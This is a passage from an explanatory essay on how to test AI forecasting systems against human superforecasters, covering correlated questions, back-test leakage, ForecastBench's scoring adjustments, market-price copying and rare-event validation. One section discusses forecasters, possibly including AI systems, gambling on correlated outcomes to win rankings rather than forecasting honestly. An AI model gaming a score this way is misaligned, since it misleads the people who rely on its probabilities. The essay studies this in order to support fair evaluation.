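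*ForecastBench* (2024), which introduced the benchmark, acknowledges that its tests treat questions as independent and may therefore overstate confidence. It cites the variety of its topics and sources as some reassurance. Variety reduces the clustering, but half of the 6,402 questions in the original bank came from one database of armed conflict, and another 509 used stock-market data. A market crash could decide most of the stock-market questions in the same way.

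Correcting for correlation widens the confidence interval, which makes it easier to claim a tie and harder to show non-inferiority. A vendor who wants to advertise a tie therefore benefits from correlated questions, as long as the test corrects for the correlation.

Simulated worlds, unlike real seasons, can be run again. In *ForecastBench-Sim*, Lee, Merrill and colleagues (2026) paused a city simulator, a strategy game and an epidemic model, and asked 24 language models what would happen next. They then ran each world forward about 1,000 times from the same point with different random events. The share of runs in which an event happens gives its probability to within about 1.6 percentage points (one standard error), so a forecast that is 10 points off has a squared error very close to 0.01, and luck in the outcome hardly matters. But 750 of the questions came from only eight games, and a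 model might suit some games better than others, so those questions still form eight clusters however many times the games are replayed.

### Betting every answer on one event

Correlated questions also reward gambling. A forecaster in September 2024 might have had to answer hundreds of questions about American policy in 2025 while thinking the presidential election was evenly balanced. An honest forecaster would estimate each probability under both possible winners and average the two. A gambler would assume one candidate was certain to win and answer every question accordingly. The gambler would have about an even chance of beating the honest forecaster on almost every question.

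*Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* reduces this to coins. A hidden fair coin decides whether a whole series of later tosses has a two-thirds or a one-third chance of heads. Three forecasters predict the series:

| Forecast for every toss | Log score if heads are likelier | Log score if tails are likelier | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2/3 heads | 0.64 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| 1/3 heads | 0.87 | 0.64 | 0.75 |
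| 1/2 heads | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 |

The calibrated forecaster, who says one half, has the best score on average (lower is better). But one of the gamblers does better in either case. Over 100 tosses, the calibrated forecaster comes first only about 4 per cent of the time, and each gambler about 48 per cent.

A significance test that assumes independence makes this worse. Over 300 tosses, a given gambler has about a 42 per cent chance of being "significantly better" than the calibrated forecaster. With more tosses, that chance approaches 50 per cent, because the extra tosses give a more precise estimate of the hidden coin's effect without adding a second hidden coin.

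Some people gamble in this way on purpose. The winner of one 2022 forecasting contest admitted to choosing answers to maximise the chance of winning rather than the accuracy of each answer. It is unclear whether AI systems do this, and *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* points out that their forecasts are not very consistent with one another. But a system can also gamble unintentionally. If it is overconfident that the monsoon will fail, it will give high probabilities to every export ban that would follow, and a dry year will put it at the top of the ministry's table. Testing over separate seasons exposes this, since a forecaster who bets on an even chance each time will win three seasons in a row only one time in eight.

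### Several models, few opinions

Consulting several AI systems may give the ministry little protection against one system's errors, because different systems' errors can be highly correlated. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) gave 568 resolved Metaculus questions to GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. The correlation between two models' errors, defined as forecast minus outcome, ranged from 0.74 to 0.82, with a mean of 0.77. Spiro cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for people.

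The clustering formula also applies to opinions. Three models with a correlation of 0.77 count as 3/(1 + 2 × 0.77), or about 1.2 independent opinions, while three people with a correlation of 0.2 count as about 2.1. Spiro estimates about 1.3 for the models, which is the limit the formula approaches as more models are added.

The correlation of 0.77 probably overstates how far the models share misjudgements, because their errors are measured against the same outcomes, which depend partly on chance. Suppose an event has a 50 per cent chance, and two forecasters each toss their own coin to decide whether to forecast 30 or 70 per cent. Their misjudgements are independent, but their errors, as Spiro defines them, have a correlation of 0.86. Chance probably does not explain all of the correlation in his data, since the best model had a Brier score of 0.161 and the Metaculus community had 0.084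 on the same questions. The models are also old, and they answered without searching for news.

How much the models disagree can be measured without the influence of luck. The squared error of an average forecast equals the average squared error of the individual forecasts minus the average squared distance between each forecast and the group's mean. In *LLM-SoccerArena* (2026), averaging seven models' forecasts for 104 football matches improved on the typical model's Brier score by only 0.0047, while the models' scores ranged from 0.506 to 0.546. If those scores add up the squared errors for a home win, a draw and an away win, the models typically differed from their average by about 4 percentage points, so the seven forecasts together added little to any one of them.

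Newer models still make similar forecasts, with some exceptions. Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, ran five systems on 113 yes-or-no questions from a Metaculus tournament. GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5 gave forecasts close to Gemini 3 Pro's, while Grok 4 and a model fine-tuned for forecasting differed more. The researchers then tried every permitted way of combining five forecasts. Leaving Grok 4 out of the best combination lowered the score by about 1.7 points on Metaculus's scale, although Grok 4 was the third most accurate system on its own. Leaving out GPT-5 or Gemini lowered it by less than 0.1. The researchers chose and scored the combinations on the same 113 questions and reported no confidence intervals, so the size of these effects is uncertain.

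Better models may not be more independent. *Unanimously Bullish* (2026) cites a study of more than three hundred language models, which found that errors were most correlated among the larger and more accurate ones, even when different companies had built them. If three such systems all put the chance of an export ban at 40 per cent, the ministry should be only slightly more confident in that figure than if it had asked one.

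Its analysts may provide a more independent check. *TimeSeek* (2026) evaluated ten models and found correlations of 0.19 to 0.41 between the size of a model's errors and the size of a prediction market's errors on the same questions. These figures ignore the direction of the errors, so they are not directly comparable with Spiro's 0.77. But they suggest that models and human traders often go wrong on different questions, and that averaging an AI's forecast with a human one could improve accuracy more than averaging two similar AIs.

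## Which questions and which human baseline make a fair comparison

A large sample of independent questions can still mislead if the AI had help it will not have in real use, or if the humans worked under worse conditions than usual. These problems push the average score in one direction, so adding questions only makes the wrong answer look more certain.

### Answers that leak into back-tests

The grain ministry can collect hundreds of scores most quickly with a back-test, in which it gives the AI old questions and asks for the forecasts it would have made at the time. The results arrive within hours instead of months. But a back-test is valid only if the AI has no information from after the forecast date, which is hard to ensure.

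Sometimes the fact that a question has resolved reveals the answer. Suppose someone asked in 2024 whether a supplier would ban grain exports before 2036. If a 2026 back-test counts that question as resolved, the ban must have happened, because nobody can record a "no" until 2036. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* found that at least 3.8 per cent of the questions in one published set had resolved early in this way. In another set, at least 10 per cent were trivial for a forecaster who knew they had resolved by August 2024.

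Questions that researchers write from news reports after the events can also give away their answers, since newspapers mostly report things that happened. In one such set, even weak classifiers got more than 80 per cent of the yes-or-no questions right. One question was whether a body would be found in a trash can on a particular block of a Detroit street in early November 2024, which nobody would have thought to ask beforehand.

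Search tools are another source of leaks. Search engines let users exclude pages published after a given date, but websites often update a page without changing its date. A search for the Japanese group Nihon Hidankyo, limited to January to September 2024, returned a page dated 14 January that mentioned the Nobel Peace Prize the group won in October. Even pages with correct dates can leak information through their ranking. A search for "wuhan" limited to pages from before December 2018 prominently featured the Wuhan Institute of Virology, which became widely known only during the COVID-19 pandemic.

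In *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, the computer scientist Kevin Murphy (2026) back-tested his own system with four safeguards against leaks of information from after the forecast date. He filtered searches by date, had a language model remove suspicious results, cut off the data tools at the forecast date and blocked the websites that settle the questions. A second model checked the remaining search results and found leaks in 1.5 per cent of them. If an AI read 20 results per question and the leaks fell at random, it would see at least one leak on about a quarter of the questions.

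The AI may also have learned the outcome in training. Developers publish a knowledge cutoff date for each model but do not guarantee it. OpenAI's GPT-4o had an official cutoff of October 2023 and normally answered that it did not know when the American and Chinese presidents met that year. When a prompt told it that its cutoff was November, it gave the correct date, 15 November. This may have been a guess, since press reports in October had discussed a possible visit. A model's release date is a safer limit on its knowledge than its stated cutoff, as long as the developer has not since added newer facts to the model's standing instructions.

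Leakage may have affected some published claims that AI matches humans, including the one about the system that narrowly beat a human crowd on 177 past questions. According to *AI forecasting in 2026*, it is plausible that later information reached the system through wrong dates in Google's index and confusion over the system's training cutoff. The system's lead also depended on a statistical adjustment that was applied to its probabilities but not to the crowd's. Without the adjustment, it scored 0.0999, worse than the crowd's 0.0952.

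### How much a leak is worth

A faint memory of the outcome can greatly improve an AI's score. Suppose an event happens, and an AI with no leaked information would have given it a 40 per cent chance, for a Brier score of 0.36. If a trace of memory moves the forecast halfway to the right answer, to 70 per cent, the score falls by three-quarters, to 0.09. In general, moving the forecast a fraction w of the way towards the outcome reduces the Brier score by a fraction w(2 − w), because the remaining error is 1 − w times as large and the score squares it.

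In *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, Zhang and Stadie (2026) measured the effect of leaked outcomes by adding them to a model's training data. They trained two copies of the model on the same news-style documents about 988 forecasting questions, but removed the outcomes from one copy's documents. One document stating the outcome improved the other copy's Brier score by about 0.01, and sixteen improved it by about 0.04.

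Researchers often check for leakage by comparing a model's scores before and after its training cutoff. Zhang and Stadie show that this check can suggest leakage where there is none. They scored five leading models only on questions that resolved at least 30 days after each model's cutoff, so none could have memorised an outcome. Four of the five still did significantly better on the earlier questions, by up to 0.061 relative to the crowd's Brier score. A model's training data is legitimately more useful for predicting the weeks just after its cutoff than the following year.

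Their alternative is to look for an abrupt drop in performance at the cutoff. Such a drop suggests leakage because legitimate knowledge should become outdated gradually, while memory of outcomes stops at the cutoff. Under further assumptions, an analyst can estimate how much leakage lowered the Brier score over the whole back-test and add that amount back.

Zhang and Stadie found a drop of 0.078 (95 per cent interval 0.057 to 0.124) at the December 2025 cutoff of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, based on 60 questions before the cutoff and 339 after it. This figure describes questions near the cutoff and may overstate the average effect, since the same kind of estimate was about twice the true average in the experiment with planted leaks. In a separate comparison of five models, they found no significant leakage, but the tests could reliably detect only effects of at least 0.046 to 0.098. Even 0.046 is more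 than 40 times the gap between the best AI systems and superforecasters on ForecastBench. A back-test could therefore pass this check and still contain enough leakage to create a false tie.

### How ForecastBench compares answers to different questions

ForecastBench avoids these leaks because all its questions are about the future. Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger describe its current design in *How well can large language models predict the future?* Every two weeks, the Forecasting Research Institute issues 500 yes-or-no questions. Software uses templates to generate half of them from data series. One of these asked whether the Philippines would have more riots over a certain 30 days than its recent average. The other half, known as market questions, come from prediction markets and forecasting platforms. One asked whether a human would set foot on Mars by 2030.

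The overall score is the plain average of the scores on the two halves. For the superforecasters, this gives 57 resolved market questions the same weight as 521 results from data series.

The superforecasters answered their questions in July 2024, and the latest AI systems answered different ones, so their raw scores reflect question difficulty as well as skill. In Murphy's back-test, differences in question difficulty explained 62 per cent of the variation in scores.

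For market questions, the institute measures difficulty by the market's own error:

adjusted score = forecaster's Brier score − market price's Brier score

In Dominus's worked example, the superforecasters scored 0.0830 on their 57 resolved market questions and the market price scored 0.1003, so their adjusted score is −0.0173. The institute then adds the market's average score over all the benchmark's market questions, which was 0.0769 in August, and gets 0.0596. It converts this to the Brier Index, which Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds define in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret* as (1 − √Brier score) × 100. The result is 75.6.

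The index can change even when a forecaster's record does not. The superforecasters' index on market questions fell from 80.3 in April to 75.6 in August, although their forecasts and adjusted score stayed the same. The average difficulty of the questions had risen, and so had the amount the institute adds to everyone's score. Comparisons should therefore use either index values from the same day or the adjusted scores.

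For questions from data series, the institute has no market price to subtract, so it fits a statistical model that estimates each forecaster's skill and each question's difficulty from the observed scores. This lets it compare two forecasters through others who share questions with both. If the superforecasters beat an older AI model by 0.03 in 2024, and a new system beats that same model by 0.03 in 2026, the method rates the new system and the superforecasters as equal. In practice, older AI models drop out of the calculation as their knowledge ages, so the comparison has to pass through several models, and each step adds error. If four steps had equal and independent errors, the standard error of the whole comparison would be twice that of a single step.

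In the institute's simulations, rankings based on adjusted scores correlated 0.91 with the true ranking, compared with 0.64 for unadjusted Brier scores. Dominus also checked whether the superforecasters had been lucky with their mix of market questions. Correcting for the mix changed their adjusted score by only 0.0006, in their favour.

Neither check shows whether markets are equally hard to beat in both years. If prices have become more accurate since 2024, beating them by 0.02 now takes more skill, so the adjustment undervalues today's AI systems. It overvalues them if prices have become less accurate.

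### The July 2026 parity claim

On 16 July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute reported that several AI systems had probably reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench. The institute tested whether each system's overall accuracy differed from the superforecasters' and found one-sided p-values of 0.41 for a system from Cassi, 0.16 and 0.15 for two from xAI, and 0.14 for one from Google DeepMind. None of these is low enough to reject equal accuracy.

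However, the four results are not equally close. The superforecasters were still 0.1 index points ahead of the best AI systems in Harford's figures from September. If all four systems were also slightly behind in July, a flat prior gives a 41 per cent chance that Cassi's system was truly better than the superforecasters, but only a 14 per cent chance that Google DeepMind's was, even though both are described as "statistically indistinguishable" from the superforecasters.

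The institute also reported that 17 AI systems ranked above the superforecasters on its preliminary leaderboard for data-series questions, and that Cassi's system had become the first to rank above them on market questions. It considers the second result more significant because market questions often require judgement about novel, one-off events.

Cassi's lead on market questions could easily be due to chance. On Dominus's August figures, its adjusted score was better than the superforecasters' by 0.0047. The confidence intervals for the two scores imply a standard error of about 0.012 for the difference, so the interval for Cassi's lead runs from about 0.020 worse to 0.029 better. The interval is wide partly because Cassi and the superforecasters answered different questions, so their scores could not be compared question by question.

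The institute acknowledged most of these problems. It warned that its comparison relies on an extrapolation from 2024 that grows less reliable over time, and that results may shift as more questions resolve. It also noted that the confidence intervals overlap substantially and are more consistent with parity than with an AI lead.

It promised a new round of forecasts from superforecasters for autumn 2026, and Harford reported that it was gathering more human forecasts. No results had appeared by early December. When Alexander wrote in November that AI forecasters equal or beat top humans, he still cited the July post.

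### What the 2024 human baseline measured

Good Judgment replied to the July post within about a week. It sells superforecasters' work, so it loses business if customers decide that AI is as good. But its objections can be checked against the study's design, and several hold up.

Its main criticism is that the institute compared constantly improving AI systems with a single snapshot of humans from July 2024. This is less unfair than it may sound, because the superforecasters' scores come from questions they answered with the information available in 2024. But the humans and the AI systems share no questions, so the comparison depends on the difficulty adjustment. There are also no new human answers, so the human sample grows only as old questions resolve. The snapshot also predates the AI tools that human forecasters can use now.

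The working conditions are a stronger objection. According to Good Judgment, participants faced many questions under severe time pressure, and about eight superforecasters answered each one. The 2024 superforecasters worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts. Good Judgment's basic paid projects use 16 or more superforecasters, who update their forecasts as news arrives, and assign other people to challenge their reasoning. Good Judgment also cites randomised trials in which teams consistently outperformed individuals. ForecastBench may therefore show that AI matches superforecasters working quickly and separately, which is a lower standard than matching a team working as it would for a client.

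A commenter on the forum version of *How well can large language models predict the future* objected that it was unfair to the AI to compare one model with the median of many superforecasters, because a median is usually more accurate than the individual forecasts behind it. The leading entries have since reduced this disadvantage. Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds report in *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* that xAI averaged eight forecasts from its model, while Cassi combined several models.

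To address both objections, the grain ministry should compare the team it would otherwise use, working as it normally does, with the AI system it would buy, run as it would be in service. If five analysts normally discuss a question for an hour, the test should let them do that.

Good Judgment also criticised the questions, which did not come from decision-makers. It pointed out that some market questions, such as whether July 2026 would be the warmest July ever measured, can be answered from ordinary records. AI developers also now know the templates for the data questions and can prepare for them, while the superforecasters saw them for the first time.

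Good Judgment's evidence about its own work is more limited. It reports that AI has not equalled its superforecasters in work for clients, but admits that the sample is small. It also cites Metaculus's finding that professional forecasters beat AI systems "by a large margin". That finding held until mid-2025 but not in Spring 2026.

### The market price as a hidden helper

On ForecastBench's main leaderboard, forecasters receive the market price from ten days before their forecasts are due. Copying that price is an effective strategy. Bastani and colleagues found that forecasts from GPT-4.5, then the best model on market questions, had a 0.994 correlation with the prices it received. The model repeated the price exactly on 26 of 122 questions, and its forecasts were typically half a percentage point from the price.

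Dominus calculated what copying is worth. These are the scores on market questions in August 2026:

| Forecaster | Brier Index |
|---|---|
| Always says 50 per cent | 50.0 |
| ForecastBench's own test models, without the price | 51.5 |
| The same models with the price | 68.1 |
| Copies the price supplied | 70.9 |
| Superforecasters | 75.6 |
| Cassi's system | 76.6 |

Without the price, the test models did little better than a forecaster who always says 50 per cent. With the price, they improved by more than 16 points, but they would have done better still by copying it unchanged. About three-quarters of leaderboard entries scored no higher than copying the price would have.

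The superforecasters and Cassi's system improved on the market price by 4.7 and 5.7 points, but the evidence that either beats the market is not statistically significant after correcting for 527 tests. The superforecasters also saw the price, and some relied on it. One wrote, "I think the current market price of 36% is about right." Because both they and the AI had the price, the comparison is not one-sided, but their scores measure how well they improve on a market rather than how well they forecast without one.

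Withholding the price from the prompt may not be enough, because a system with web access can look it up. A price from the day the forecasts were due would have scored 72.3, better than the older price. Cassi's system uses prices openly. It compares its own forecast with the market price and prompts a language model to reconsider if the two differ significantly. Bastani and colleagues report that this step improved an earlier version's Brier score by nearly 0.01, about twice the current system's lead over the superforecasters on market questions.

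Murphy's back-test included a baseline without AI that used the market price as its forecast for market questions and the historical frequency for data questions. Of the four AI systems he compared with it, only his own was significantly better overall, and none was significantly better on market questions.

Few of the ministry's questions will have a market. If nobody is betting on whether its supplier will ban exports, the AI has to forecast without a price, and its ForecastBench score is a poor guide to how well it will do. The score of 51.5 is probably too pessimistic, since those test models had no search tools. If a good market exists, the ministry can use its price for free, and the AI is worth paying for only if it improves on that price.

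### Forecasts of Federal Reserve decisions

In July 2026, the Financial Times compared an AI system, the market and superforecasters on the Federal Reserve's interest-rate decisions. Good Judgment's summary describes the comparison as a back-test starting in November 2024, with controls to stop the AI from using later information. The AI was only as accurate as the market.

The AI may have failed to beat the market because it relied on market forecasts. Before the April 2026 meeting, it wrote that it had "relied heavily on market-based trackers", and it gave similar reasons before the September 2025 meeting. The newspaper concluded that the AI "does not yet possess the judgment to see where the market errs". Any leakage in the back-test would have helped the AI, so its failure to beat the market is more credible than a win would have been.

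According to Good Judgment, the superforecasters have consistently beaten the market on these decisions. Good Judgment's *Alternative data* cites an earlier Financial Times article that found them 30 per cent more accurate than futures prices in 2024 and 2025. Before the rate cut at the September 2025 meeting, they put the probability of a cut at 100 per cent, while the market's estimate was in the low 90s and the AI's fell below 90 for a time.

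This is some evidence of skill, but the sample is small. The Federal Reserve normally holds eight scheduled meetings a year, so the back-test can have covered only about 14. A forecaster who is more confident than the market will also beat it most of the time, even when the market's probabilities are correct. If the market correctly gave 93 per cent at ten meetings, a forecaster who always said 100 would have a 48 per cent chance of beating it at all ten. That forecaster would still have the worse expected Brier score, and a single surprise would incur an infinite penalty under the log score.

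Good Judgment's *Testing Polymarket's "Most Accurate" Claim* compares superforecasters with the Polymarket prediction market on 25 meetings of four central banks. Both sides forecast the same decisions, which is the right design. But if their forecasts typically differed by 10 percentage points, the standard error of the score difference could be as large as 0.02. Central banks often react to the same events, which could make the error even larger.

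### Questions that are nearly settled

Half of ForecastBench's market questions have a price within 5 percentage points of 0 or 100 per cent. Competent forecasters give similar answers to such questions, so their scores hardly differ. For example, if the true probability is 3 per cent, a forecaster who says 2 per cent has an expected Brier score only 0.0003 better than one who says 5 per cent.

Questions on which the forecasters agree shrink the average difference between them, as the obvious questions did in the earlier Spring 2026 example. The table is calculated for a hypothetical AI that is worse than the analysts by 0.02 on contested questions, with a standard deviation of 0.2, and always agrees with them on the rest.

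| Share of questions that are contested | Average shortfall | Questions needed to detect it |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.020 | about 780 |
| Half | 0.010 | about 1,580 |
| One in ten | 0.002 | about 7,900 |

The test always needs about 790 contested questions, but a vendor with the last set could advertise 7,900 questions and a gap of 0.002.

The mix of questions can also favour one kind of forecaster. Dominus found that entries did best relative to the market on questions where the price was least certain. Their performance relative to the market differed by an average of 0.035 between the most and least certain questions, twice the superforecasters' lead over the market. Two benchmarks with different shares of uncertain questions could therefore give different results for the same forecaster.

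The ministry should keep questions that look settled, because even a 3 per cent chance of losing its main supplier may matter to it. It can report them separately, using a rule that it sets before seeing any forecasts. For example, it could separate questions about events that have happened in fewer than one in twenty past quarters.

### A specification for the ministry's test

Metaculus's test comes closest to a fair design among the public tests, because current professionals and AI systems answer the same live questions. But the bots forecast after the professionals and may see later news. The questions also come from Metaculus rather than from an organisation with a decision to make.

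Good Judgment has proposed a new competition in which public and private decision-makers nominate the questions and forecasters keep updating their answers. The grain ministry can run a smaller version for itself:

1. Officials list the decisions they expect to make over the next year and write the questions that would affect them. Neither the vendor nor the analysts choose which questions count.
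2. Every question has a fixed closing date, by which an official can confirm either answer. The ministry scores none before that date, even if the event happens early.
3. The AI and the analysts forecast on the same day, with the same background material, and neither sees the other's answer. If forecasts can change later, both sides update on the same schedule.
4. The analysts work in their usual team, with the time and tools they normally have, and the ministry decides in advance how to combine their forecasts. The vendor does the same for the AI and records which version it used.
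5. Where a market exists, both sides see its price or neither does, and the ministry keeps a log of the AI's searches to check. It scores the price as a third forecaster.
6. The ministry also scores the historical frequency of each type of event, and reports contested and nearly settled questions separately.

The ministry can still use back-tests to narrow a long list of AI systems, since a mistake at that stage only gives a place in the live test to the wrong system. But leakage may help some systems more than others, so the one with the best back-test may simply have been exposed to the most answers. Testing two or three systems live gives some protection against this, and takes no more of the analysts' time because every system answers the same questions.

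## Rare events with large consequences

The grain ministry can learn from a fair live test how well an AI forecasts ordinary export bans. But the ministry also has to plan for much rarer events, such as all its suppliers stopping exports in the same quarter. Suppose the chance of that is 0.1 per cent per quarter, or about once in 250 years. No test the ministry can run will include enough such events to show whether the AI or human forecasters predict them better.

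Mistakes about rare events hardly affect an average score. Suppose a test includes ten questions about disasters that each have a 1 per cent chance, and the AI gives each of them 0.1 per cent. It has understated the risk tenfold, but this worsens its expected Brier score by only 0.009², or about 0.00008, per question, and about 0.0008 over all ten. The AI would more than make up for this by moving its forecast on one ordinary question from 60 to 61 per cent when the true chance is 70, which improves its expected score on that question by 0.0019. It can therefore have a better average score than human forecasters and still be dangerously wrong about disasters.

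### Eight events in 7,800 questions

Testing only on rare events takes a great many questions. The table applies the earlier sample-size formula to a forecaster who gives the true probability and another who gives three times that probability.

| True probability | Other forecast | Questions needed | Expected to resolve yes | Time at 300 questions a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 30% | about 71 | 7 | 3 months |
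| 1% | 3% | about 780 | 8 | 2.6 years |
| 0.1% | 0.3% | about 7,800 | 8 | 26 years |
| 0.01% | 0.03% | about 78,000 | 8 | 260 years |

The test needs seven or eight events to happen, however rare they are. The questions must also be independent, but one war or drought can cause many disasters at once. Switching to the log score does not help, because the case in the third row would then need about 11,600 questions.

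Even these figures are rough, because the formula assumes that the average score difference follows a bell curve. This approximation is poor when only about eight events are expected, since the count can't fall below zero but can rise well above 16. With 7,800 questions, the usual test favours the forecaster who correctly says 0.1 per cent only if nine or fewer events happen. The chance of that is 74 per cent, not the intended 80.

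The approximation also favours the forecaster who gives the lower probability. If the true chance were 0.2 per cent, the two forecasters would have equal expected Brier scores, and the test should wrongly pick each of them 2.5 per cent of the time. It actually picks the lower forecaster 5.1 per cent of the time and the higher one 1.0 per cent. When few events happen by chance, the lower forecaster scores better and the measured standard deviation shrinks, so the lead looks more significant than it is.

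With 300 questions and a true chance of 0.1 per cent on each, there is a 74 per cent chance that no event happens. Every score difference is then identical, so the measured standard deviation is zero and the test gives the lower forecast a certain win. Yet 300 questions without an event are only 1.8 times as likely if the true chance is 0.1 per cent as if it is 0.3 per cent. For counts this small, the ministry should calculate the probability of each number of events directly from the binomial distribution.

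### The rule of three

A record with no failures still gives an upper limit on the failure rate. If each of n independent trials has a probability p of failure, the chance of no failures is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−np) when p is small. The 95 per cent upper limit is the value of p that makes this chance 5 per cent. Since e^(−3) is about 0.05, the limit is about 3/n.

Suppose the AI gives 0.1 per cent to each of 300 events and none of them happens. The upper limit on the risk is 3/300, or 1 per cent, so the record is consistent with a risk almost ten times the AI's forecast. Lowering the limit to 0.1 per cent would take 3,000 such events, none of which happened. If one does happen, the 3 in the formula becomes 4.7, and if two happen, it becomes 6.3.

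The best-known use of this reasoning is *Driving to Safety*, a RAND report on self-driving cars by Kalra and Paddock. It starts from the 2013 American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Dividing 3 by that rate gives 275 million miles, the distance self-driving cars would have to travel without a death to show with 95 per cent confidence that they are at least as safe as human drivers. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance.

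A car that is safer than a human driver would often fail this test. A car exactly as safe as a human driver has a 5 per cent chance of covering 275 million miles without a death, one twice as safe has a 22 per cent chance, and one ten times as safe has a 74 per cent chance. A test that allows deaths takes much longer. Kalra and Paddock calculate that showing a 20 per cent improvement over human drivers, with 80 per cent power, would take 11 billion miles, or about 500 years for the same fleet.

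*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) criticizes RAND and others for using the normal approximation, which is inaccurate for low crash numbers, and offers a method for zero to ten fatal crashes. The criticism does not apply to Kalra and Paddock's figure of 275 million miles, which they derived without the approximation. It is also weak against the RAND figure the paper cites, 5 billion miles, because that distance implies about 43 deaths, and Kalra and Paddock use the approximation only when they expect more than 30.

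Waymo, which runs robotaxis in several American cities, is now approaching the shorter distance. It reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026. At the 2013 national rate, human drivers would have been involved in about three deaths over that distance. Waymo's summary combines deaths with serious injuries, so it does not show whether the cars would pass the zero-death test.

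More common crashes take far less driving to assess. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) describes an independent study of about 50 million miles, in which Waymo had 1.28 crashes per million miles and human drivers had 4.06. Over that distance, those rates give about 64 crashes for Waymo and about 203 for human drivers, a difference far too large to be luck.

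### What testing alone can establish

Engineers met the same problem earlier with aircraft software. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli considered a system allowed to fail only once in a billion ten-hour flights. On average, one copy would run for about 10 billion hours, or more than a million years, before its first failure. Testing 10,000 copies at once would take an average of 114 years to produce one failure.

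Butler and Finelli of NASA also examined models that predict reliability from how failures become rarer as programmers fix bugs. For one program, one such model implied that programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and that finding the last would take 340,000 years. Testing tends to reveal first the bugs that cause frequent failures, so each remaining bug takes longer to find and fixing it improves reliability less.

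Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion with Bayesian methods. They considered an observer who has no prior view of a system's reliability and sees it run for t hours without failing. The observer should give it a probability of t/(t + s) of running for another s hours without failing, which is one half when s equals t. It therefore takes a billion hours of failure-free testing to justify even odds that the system will run for another billion hours without failing.

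By this formula, an AI that has missed no food crisis in ten years has a 91 per cent chance of missing none in the next year and a 50 per cent chance of missing none in the next decade. The ministry might accept those odds from an adviser, but a ten-year record is far too short to support a claim about events that happen once in 250 years.

Forecasters are also harder to test than aircraft software, because a single disaster does not prove that a forecast of 0.1 per cent was wrong, whereas a system that shuts down in flight has plainly failed.

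These arguments do not set one limit for every system. Littlewood and Strigini later rejected the numerical limits that others had attributed to them, in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011). They said that what engineers can show depends on the system, the evidence they can collect about it and what they know about similar systems.

### Adding prior evidence

Other evidence can reduce the testing needed. Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, suppose that engineers are 90 per cent sure before road tests that a car is at least 100 times safer than human drivers. Many prior distributions fit that belief, and their method uses the one that gives the least favourable conclusion about the car. If there have been no deaths so far, that prior assigns the other 10 per cent of the probability to the car being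 only just less safe than a human driver.

The prior odds that the car is safe enough are then nine to one. Confidence of 95 per cent requires odds of 19 to one, so the road tests have to multiply the odds by only 2.1, which takes 69 million fatality-free miles instead of 275 million. If the engineers are only 10 per cent sure beforehand, the odds start at one to nine and the tests have to multiply them by 171, which takes 476 million fatality-free miles.

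Someone who was already 95 per cent sure would need no road tests, so the argument depends heavily on whether that prior confidence is justified. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, suggest basing it on how often similar systems that passed the same checks later proved free of safety faults. They also point to simple safety subsystems without machine learning, such as one that stops the car, which engineers can verify by conventional methods.

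An AI forecaster has no obvious equivalent, but the ministry can add one alongside it. For example, officials could review the ministry's grain stocks whenever two suppliers restrict exports in the same month, whatever the AI forecasts. They can check a rule like that against decades of trade records, so it would increase their confidence in the warning system as a whole, though not in the AI's probabilities.

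A small doubt about a safety claim can add more risk than the claim itself allows for. In *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011) observe that people can rarely be certain that a safety claim is true, and argue for treating their confidence formally. Suppose an expert is 99 per cent sure that the ministry's warning system misses at most one crisis in 1,000, but has no idea how many it misses if that claim is wrong. The chance of missing the next crisis could then be as high as 1.1 per cent, with 1 percentage point of that coming from the expert's doubt.

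### Judging only the disasters that happened

After a disaster, people tend to ask who predicted it, which is a bad way to choose a forecaster because it favours those who exaggerate risk. Suppose 100 possible crises each have a 10 per cent chance, and ten of them happen. On those ten, a forecaster who correctly said 10 per cent every time has a Brier score of 0.81 (lower is better), while an alarmist who always said 90 per cent has 0.01. Over all 100, the accurate forecaster scores 0.09 and the alarmist scores 0.73.

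*Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) argues that if people judge forecasts only after catastrophes, "always predicting calamity becomes a worthwhile strategy", and skilled forecasters look bad. Its examples include the praise for economists who had predicted the 2008 financial crisis, and the trial of Italian scientists for not warning the public before the 2009 L'Aquila earthquake, which killed 309 people. A court convicted six scientists in 2012, but Italy's supreme court had acquitted them by late 2015.

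Lerch and colleagues demonstrated the problem with 10,000 simulated outcomes. One forecaster knew the correct average for each occasion, and an "extremist" added 2.5 to it every time. The extremist's mean squared error was about ten times as large over all outcomes, 6.96 against 0.67. But on the highest 5 per cent of outcomes, the extremist had the lower error, 1.61 against 2.12. The problem arises when outcomes are hard to predict. When the simulated outcomes were highly predictable, the first forecaster had the lower error even on the extreme ones.

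A vendor can create the same bias by showing that its AI would have predicted several famous food crises. The ministry should also test the AI on quarters without a crisis and count its false alarms. It can safely select questions by their forecasts instead of their outcomes, for example by checking how often events happened when the AI gave them a probability below 1 per cent.

### Scores that emphasise extremes

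Threshold-weighted scores let the ministry concentrate on extremes without rewarding alarmists. Suppose it asks how many tonnes of grain will fail to arrive next quarter, and each forecaster gives a probability for every possible amount. One proper score for such forecasts, the continuous ranked probability score, adds up the Brier scores for the yes-or-no questions "Will the shortfall be at most z?" over all values of z. The threshold-weighted version gives each value a weight:

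∫ w(z) × [F(z) − 1(y ≤ z)]² dz

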